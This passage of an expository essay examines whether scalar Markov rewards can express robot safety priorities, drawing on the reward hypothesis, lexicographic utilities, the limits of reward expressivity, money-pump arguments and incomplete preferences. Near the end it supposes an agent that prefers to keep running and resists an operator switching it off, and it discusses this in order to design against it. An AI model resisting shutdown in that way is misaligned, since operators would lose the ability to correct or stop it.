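- preferences that can change with the circumstances, such as whether the ship has seen the sailor;
- what the available actions and tools can be used for;
- an up-to-date picture of the situation.

The other three concern the agent's own reasoning. It has to know how reliable its information is, what type of conflict it faces, and whether a piece of information or a strategy would help resolve it. None of the ten earlier approaches compared covers all seven. The self-driving car's rulebook covers only part of the second.

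The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers designed each scenario to bring out certain kinds of knowledge, and they didn't ask people what the ship should do. They claim that an agent needs all seven kinds, not that these are enough, and they leave open how to build such an agent.

A language model was probably trained on text about fires, rescues and the other uses of a drone, so it may already have much of the general knowledge on this list. But using that knowledge takes time. On the second ASIMOV benchmark, smaller models and models with less time to compute usually made more mistakes about safety. A robot in a smoky hallway may have to choose between a quick answer and a better one, and its constitution doesn't specify how long it should think.

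## What a single reward can and cannot express

The designers of these systems used ranks, formulas and sentences, but one well-chosen reward might have produced the same behavior. In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out the conditions that a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright.

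### Four axioms about preferences

Four of these conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They considered preferences between *lotteries*, which are options with a known probability for each outcome, such as a route with a 5% chance of a bump. Their axioms are:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
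- *Transitivity*: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- *Independence*: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, then a coin flip between $A$ and $C$ is at least as good as a flip of the same coin between $B$ and $C$, and the reverse also holds. The coin may be biased.
- *Continuity*: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then some biased coin makes a flip between $A$ and $C$ exactly as good as $B$.

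An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a scalar utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Continuity turns a ranking into magnitudes. The kitchen robot's ranking of clean, dirty and broken plates didn't settle whether it should risk a clumsy wash. If the robot is indifferent between leaving the plate dirty and a wash with a 90% chance of cleaning it and a 10% chance of breaking it, then setting the clean plate's utility to 1 and the broken plate's to 0 gives the dirty plate a utility of 0.9.

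If washing a plate risks injuring a person instead of breaking the plate, and avoiding injuries outranks everything else, then a wash with no risk of injury is better than a dirty plate, but a wash with any risk at all is worse. No probability of injury makes the robot indifferent between washing the plate and leaving it dirty, so a strict priority violates continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use this argument to prove that no scalar utility can represent such a priority.

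Incomparability violates completeness. When a rulebook doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, squeezing past an obstacle is neither better nor worse than crossing the line, nor are the two equally good.

### When a large weight works

Designers often use a large weight to approximate a strict priority, and sometimes it gives exactly the same ranking. Suppose a delivery robot should put avoiding bumps ahead of avoiding delay, and measures delay in whole minutes from 0 to 10. A penalty of 11 points per bump and 1 point per minute gives the right ranking, because an extra bump adds 11 points and a shorter delay can remove at most 10. If the penalty per bump were 10, one bump with no delay would tie with a 10-minute delay and no bumps. The planner that sorted a car's violations into bands used the same arithmetic.

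A fixed penalty for bumps stops working once chance is involved. If the penalty is 11, a route with a 5% chance of a bump has an expected penalty of 0.55, so the robot would take it to save a single minute. A penalty of 21 would prevent that, but a 1% chance of a bump would require a penalty above 100, and no finite penalty is large enough for every probability.

In a known building with a fixed list of routes, a large enough penalty does put the routes in the right order. If the risks on any two routes are either equal or differ by at least 0.1 percentage points, and delays differ by at most 10 minutes, any penalty above 10,000 is enough. In another building, where risks differ by as little as 0.01 points, the designer might need 100,000. Large penalties also magnify errors in estimated risk. With a penalty of 10,000, a learning robot that overestimated the risk on one route by one percentage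 point would accept a delay of up to 100 minutes to avoid that route.

If both scores can take any value in a range, no weight works, even when outcomes don't depend on chance, and neither does any other formula that produces one number. Let safety $x$ and comfort $y$ each run from 0 to 1, with safety ranked first. Suppose a function $u(x, y)$ gave every pair a number in the right order. At each level of safety, $u(x,1)$ would be higher than $u(x,0)$, and the gap between them would contain a fraction. The gaps for different levels of safety couldn't overlap, because even the least comfortable ride at a higher level of safety ranks above the most comfortable one at a lower level. Each level of safety would therefore have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so $u$ can't exist.

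Because a real computer stores each value with a limited number of digits, two values can be combined into one number. With three decimal places each, a safety of 0.731 and a comfort of 0.402 become 0.731402, and comparing such numbers gives the right order. However, this is a weighted sum in which safety has 1,000 times the weight of comfort, so it fails under uncertainty just as the other weights do.

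### Two numbers in order of priority

A robot with a strict priority can still use expected values. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the three axioms other than continuity correspond to a list of utilities, which the agent compares lexicographically. The theorem doesn't specify the list's length. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if there is one kind of unsafe outcome that the agent would never risk for any gain, and if its preferences about safe outcomes satisfy continuity.

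The first number, $P$, is the probability that the run stays safe. The second, $V$, is the expected reward, with unsafe runs counting as zero. For a safe step $e$ followed by the rest of the run, $\tau$, they satisfy

$$P(e\cdot\tau) = P(\tau), \qquad V(e\cdot\tau) = P(\tau)\,r(e) + \gamma\,V(\tau).$$

Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and the rest of the trip has a 90% chance of being safe. The delivery adds only 9 points to $V$, because an accident later in the trip cancels everything the robot has earned. The robot compares $P$ first and uses $V$ only to break ties.

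All unsafe runs are equally bad in this model, so a robot that can no longer avoid an accident has no reason to make it less severe. A rulebook that scores collisions by their energy handles this case better. Hausner's general theorem allows longer lists, which could rank one kind of accident above another.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that with lexicographic rewards, as with ordinary ones, every finite environment has a policy that never randomizes and is the best from every starting state. The proof requires every number in the list to be discounted, but their safety probability isn't, so the theorem doesn't directly cover their main example. They don't propose a new learning method. They concede that goals nobody would ever trade off may be uncommon in practice, and that a scalar reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

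### One entrance and one exit

A reward in an MDP is more limited than a utility in general. It is *Markov*, which means that it depends only on the current state and action and not on what happened earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent with such a reward. They consider three ways to define a task:

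- A *set of acceptable policies*. All of these should be optimal, and every other policy should be worse.
- An *ordering of policies*, such as a few excellent ones, some tolerable ones and some to avoid. It can leave some pairs unranked.
- An *ordering of trajectories*, for instance "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty".

For each definition, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. A steward robot at the station could have this task. It goes back and forth between the north and south doors, waving people either in or out at each. One door should be the entrance and the other the exit, but it doesn't matter which is which.

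Let $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ be the rewards for waving people in or out at the north door, and $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ the rewards at the south door. If the robot starts in the north, the policy "in at the north, out at the south" has the return

$$J(\text{in},\text{out}) = \frac{n_{\text{in}} + \gamma\, s_{\text{out}}}{1-\gamma^2},$$

and the other three policies have returns of the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

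$$J(\text{in},\text{out}) + J(\text{out},\text{in}) = J(\text{in},\text{in}) + J(\text{out},\text{out}),$$

because each side contains each of the four rewards once. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with a return of $V$. The left side is then $2V$. Neither forbidden policy can have a return above $V$, but together they have to reach $2V$, so each has a return of exactly $V$. The two forbidden policies, with two entrances or two exits, are therefore optimal as well.

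The equation also rules out the weaker aim of having both acceptable policies score above both forbidden ones without having to be equally good. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or how the actions move the robot would not solve the problem. A larger example is a robot on a grid that may go north, south, east or west as long as it always goes in the same direction.

The station manager could pick one arrangement and reward the robot for waving people in at the north and out at the south. This works because that policy is then the only optimal one, but the reward doesn't express the manager's indifference between this arrangement and its reverse. If a crowd is already streaming in through the south door, the robot has no reason to switch to the reverse arrangement, although the manager would be just as happy with it.

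### A program that looks for the reward

For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that returns a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does, so a designer doesn't have to find out by trial and error.

The algorithm computes how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's return. The requirement that one policy have a higher return than another is therefore a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns, and a standard method called linear programming can solve many such inequalities at once. The program finds the rewards that separate good policies from bad ones by the largest margin. If that margin is zero, as it is for the two doors, no reward expresses the task.

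For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. If the acceptable policies beat these neighbors, they beat all the others too. The computing time grows moderately with the number of policies on the designer's list, but the list can be very long. With 20 states and two actions, there are over a million policies to rank. The program also needs an exact model of the environment.

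Inexpressible tasks don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no reward could express some of the sets. Sets of very different policies were the hardest to express, which fits the example of the two doors. They also proved that a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. A manager who writes a reward before knowing which station the robot will work in may therefore fail, even though each station has a suitable reward.

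### Worst cases, gambles and keeping a way back

How limited reward is depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is a single policy that doesn't randomize or depend on the past, there is always a Markov reward that makes it optimal. For example, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. But to write that reward, the designer must already know what the robot should do in every state.

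Skalse and Abate therefore require a reward to rank all policies correctly. Their reason is that a robot in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to favor the better of two imperfect ones. By this standard, they prove that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. This excludes four common ways of combining them, apart from cases where the objectives hardly conflict or a threshold makes no difference:

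| Rule | Which of two policies is better |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | The one with the higher expected total on the first objective, with later objectives breaking ties |
| Best worst case | The one whose lowest total across the objectives is higher |
| Most targets met | The one that reaches its target on more of the objectives |
| Threshold first | The one that does better on the first objective, until both reach a threshold, and after that the one that does better on the second |

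Adding up weighted scores can't replace a rule that favors whoever is worse off. For example, a hospital robot can bring meals only to ward A, bring them only to ward B, or alternate. Serving only one ward gives that ward 10 points and the other none, while alternating gives each ward 5. A manager who cares about the worse-off ward wants the robot to alternate. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the three policies score $10w_A$, $10w_B$ and $5w_A + 5w_B$. The last score is the average of the other two, so no choice of weights makes it higher than both.

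Strict priority also fails by this standard, even in a building where a penalty of 10,000 puts every route in the right order. If the robot may choose its route at random, the difference in risk between two policies can be arbitrarily small, so no single penalty is large enough to order every pair of policies correctly. The best policy would still rank first, though, so the failure may not matter to a designer whose robot reliably finds that policy.

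The second class of tasks involves risk. A designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually represent this preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root of the total. Skalse and Abate prove that no new Markov reward can reproduce this preference in general. If two Markov rewards rank every possible trajectory in the same order, the returns of one are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. (The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which almost always holds in practice.) A suitable reward may exist for a particular environment where many trajectories are impossible, but it would encourage different behavior in other environments.

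The third class, *modal* tasks, concerns what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". The robot doesn't have to go back, but it must never go anywhere it can't return from. A designer who knows the building can express this task by listing the places with no way back and penalizing the robot for entering them. But if a task really depends on what is possible, no single reward works in every building. Linear temporal logic can't express the instruction either, because its formulas only describe what actually happens.

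Teaching a robot to avoid places from which it could quickly fall can be safer than teaching it only to avoid falling. A robot that learns in simulation only to avoid falling down the stairs may roll along the top step, and it will fall if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. A robot that learns to avoid places from which it could quickly fall keeps some distance from the stairs, but it needs a model of what its actions can lead to, which many learning agents don't have.

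### What memory can repair

Many of these failures occur because the reward depends only on the present. The steward robot's problem disappears if its state includes what it did at the last door. The manager can then give it 1 point each time it does the opposite of what it did before. Both acceptable arrangements earn a point at every door after the first, and the two forbidden ones earn nothing. The automaton states for the merchant's norms served the same purpose by recording whether a deadline was pending.

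Bowling and colleagues show how far this can go. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the reward for a new step $t$ can be the amount by which it changes that utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so maximizing their expected total is the same as maximizing expected utility. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and no real robot can remember that much. Abel and colleagues also doubt that such rewards are a practical target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

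For a Markov reward to be enough, preferences have to satisfy a fifth axiom. In terms of utilities, it requires that for every step $t$ and any two futures $A$ and $B$,

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr),$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that can depend on the step. An earlier step may reduce the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse which one is better. The two doors break this axiom, because waving people in at the south door is right after waving them out at the north door and wrong after waving them in. Bowling and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, a Markov reward exists if and only if preferences satisfy all five axioms.

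The square root of the total breaks only the fifth axiom, so a reward can express it if the robot remembers its running total. Each reward is the increase in the square root of that total. With a total of zero, the sure 5 points are worth $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the gamble on 11 is worth $\sqrt{11}/2 \approx 1.66$, so the robot takes the 5 points. With 100 points already earned, the expected square root is 10.25 for the sure option and 10.27 for the gamble, so the robot gambles. A reward that ignored the running total couldn't lead to both choices.

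Memory doesn't help with preferences that break one of the first four axioms. A limit on an average can create such a preference. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels per hour as possible while bumping into at most 0.5 people per hour on average. Its careful mode delivers 1 parcel per hour and bumps into nobody, and its fast mode delivers 3 and bumps into one person. The careful mode is better because the fast one exceeds the limit. If a coin flip decides each hour whether the robot works or stays at its dock, the fast mode averages 1.5 parcels and 0.5 bumps, which is allowed, while the careful mode averages 0.5 parcels. The fast mode is now better, although both options changed in the same way, so the preference breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such limits can break continuity too.

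Without the coin flip, the best policy is to use each mode half the time, which gives 2 parcels and 0.5 bumps per hour. With a penalty below 2 points per bump, the robot always uses the fast mode, and with a penalty above 2, it always uses the careful one. At exactly 2, every mixture is equally good, including those that break the limit. The warehouse robot that had to satisfy its formula with at least a minimum probability had this kind of goal.

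A penalty on *variance*, which measures how widely results are spread, is a less clear case. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first result, its total is always 1. The second policy is better when the penalty is more than 2 points per unit of variance. That policy requires the agent to remember the first result, and Bowling and colleagues say that adding this result to the state solves the problem.

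That makes the right policy optimal, but it doesn't reproduce all the preferences behind the penalty. If the penalty is 4 points per unit of variance, a sure total of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores only 0.5. Mixing each option half and half with a sure total of 2 changes the scores to 0.5 and 1, so the preference reverses and independence fails again. The first preference was already odd, because the agent turned down a gamble that couldn't have left it with less. The designer may want to reconsider a preference like that if a reward can't express it.

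| Preference | Axiom it breaks | Does memory help? |
|---|---|---|
| One entrance and one exit, either way round | Fifth | Yes, the robot remembers its last action |
| Square root of the total | Fifth | Yes, it keeps a running total |
| Always being able to return | None on a fixed map | Not by itself, since the robot also needs a map |
| Penalty on variance | Independence, and often the fifth | Only for finding the best policy |
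| Limit on the average number of bumps | Independence and continuity | No |
| Strict priority | Continuity | No |
| Unranked rules | Completeness | No |

Learning methods exist for many of the tasks that a Markov reward can't express. Skalse and Abate list algorithms for strict priorities, thresholds, risk and even some modal tasks.

### A money pump for a car

A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer that preferences that break the axioms are irrational, so it doesn't matter that a reward can't express them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) examines the best-known defense of the axioms. In one example, you prefer contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. You have A, and a dean lets you trade it for C, then C for B, then B for A, for \$20 each time. You agree to every trade because you prefer the contract you are getting. You end up with your original contract and \$60 less, and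 the dean can offer you the same trades again.

This argument is directed against cyclic preferences, and the preferences in a rulebook can't form a cycle. But a similar trade threatens incomplete preferences. In the rulebook's obstacle example, the short crossing of the lane boundary was better than the long one, and squeezing past was incomparable with both. Suppose the car revises its plan several times a second and accepts any new plan that isn't worse than its current one:

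1. It plans to take the short crossing.
2. It considers squeezing past, which isn't worse, and switches.
3. It considers the long crossing, which isn't worse than squeezing past, and switches again.

The car ends up with the long crossing when it could have kept the short one, even though it never accepted a plan worse than the one it had. If longer and longer crossings were available, it could keep switching to them in the same way. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody assumes that agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps.

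One defense is to switch only to plans that are strictly better. The car would then keep the short crossing. But suppose it starts with the long crossing and can reach the short one only by first switching to squeezing past, perhaps because its search changes the plan a little at a time. It would not make that switch, so it would never find the better path.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues for another defense, in which an agent remembers the options it has given up and refuses any option that is worse than one of them. The car may still switch from the short crossing to squeezing past, but it then rejects the long crossing because it gave up the short one, which is better. This never requires the car to act against its preferences, since it didn't prefer the long crossing to squeezing past.

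In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems. The link between the four axioms and utility is a theorem, but the claim that a capable agent will satisfy the axioms depends on further assumptions, and he thinks a crucial one is likely false. For the car, the key assumption is that it chooses by looking only at the plans still available. A defender of this assumption can say that the past shouldn't affect the choice, and that two cars with the same options should act alike. That is a reasonable ideal, but it is hard to see why a car should lose time for it.

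### Does the gap in the preferences survive?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue the opposite in *Why not subagents*, concluding that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must be maximizing a utility function. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy leads to something the agent prefers. Thornley replies that they consider only one rule for choosing, by which the agent rejects a trade if any of several utility functions ranks the new option lower. He agrees that this rule causes losses. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems to show that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid strictly dominated strategies.

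In any single run, an observer could explain the car's choices with a utility function. If the car squeezes past, for example, squeezing past might have a utility of 2, the short crossing 2 and the long crossing 1. But suppose the car sometimes squeezes past when it could have taken the short crossing, and on other days takes the long crossing when it could have squeezed past. Squeezing past would then need at least as much utility as the short crossing, and the long crossing at least as much as squeezing past. The long crossing would therefore need at least as much utility as the short one. But the car never takes the long crossing when the short one is available, so no single utility function fits all of its behavior.

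The gap in the agent's preferences may not last. After giving up the short crossing, the car treats squeezing past as better than the long crossing, so it acts as if it had filled one gap. Over a long series of choices, the agent might fill more and more gaps, which participants in this debate call *trammelling*. A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* objects that the proposal doesn't prevent trammelling, and only makes all of it happen at the start, when the agent settles on a plan.

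This hardly matters for a car, which can discard its rejected plans at the end of the trip. It matters more for agents whose designers want the gap in preferences to be permanent. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes creating agents that lack a preference between being shut down earlier and later. An agent that preferred to keep running might resist an operator who wanted to switch it off, and one that preferred to stop might try to get itself switched off. Exact indifference would avoid both problems, but even a tiny extra benefit to either option would end it. A missing preference would survive such a change, just as squeezing past remains incomparable with the crossing whether that crossing is short or long. If the agent gradually formed a preference, the operator would lose this protection.

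Gambles cause a separate problem, which remembering past options doesn't solve. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), the usual way to represent incomplete preferences is with a set of utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another if every function ranks it higher. Suppose a delivery robot has one function for lateness and one for bumps, with no exchange rate between them. It can either be 2 minutes late and bump into 2 people, or take a coin flip between being 3 minutes late with no bumps and being on time with 3 bumps. The coin flip averages 1.5 minutes and 1.5 bumps, so both functions favor it. The robot would therefore choose the coin flip, even though it prefers neither possible result to the first option, since one is later and the other involves more bumps.

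The paper proves that this conflict is general. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, no agent can both satisfy independence and prefer a gamble only when at least one of its results is better than some result of the alternative. Doody similarly argues that any plausible theory for such agents will violate transitivity if it also accepts that an agent shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. A designer who leaves two rules unranked therefore still has to decide how the robot should treat gambles between them, and each available answer means giving up a principle that looked harmless.
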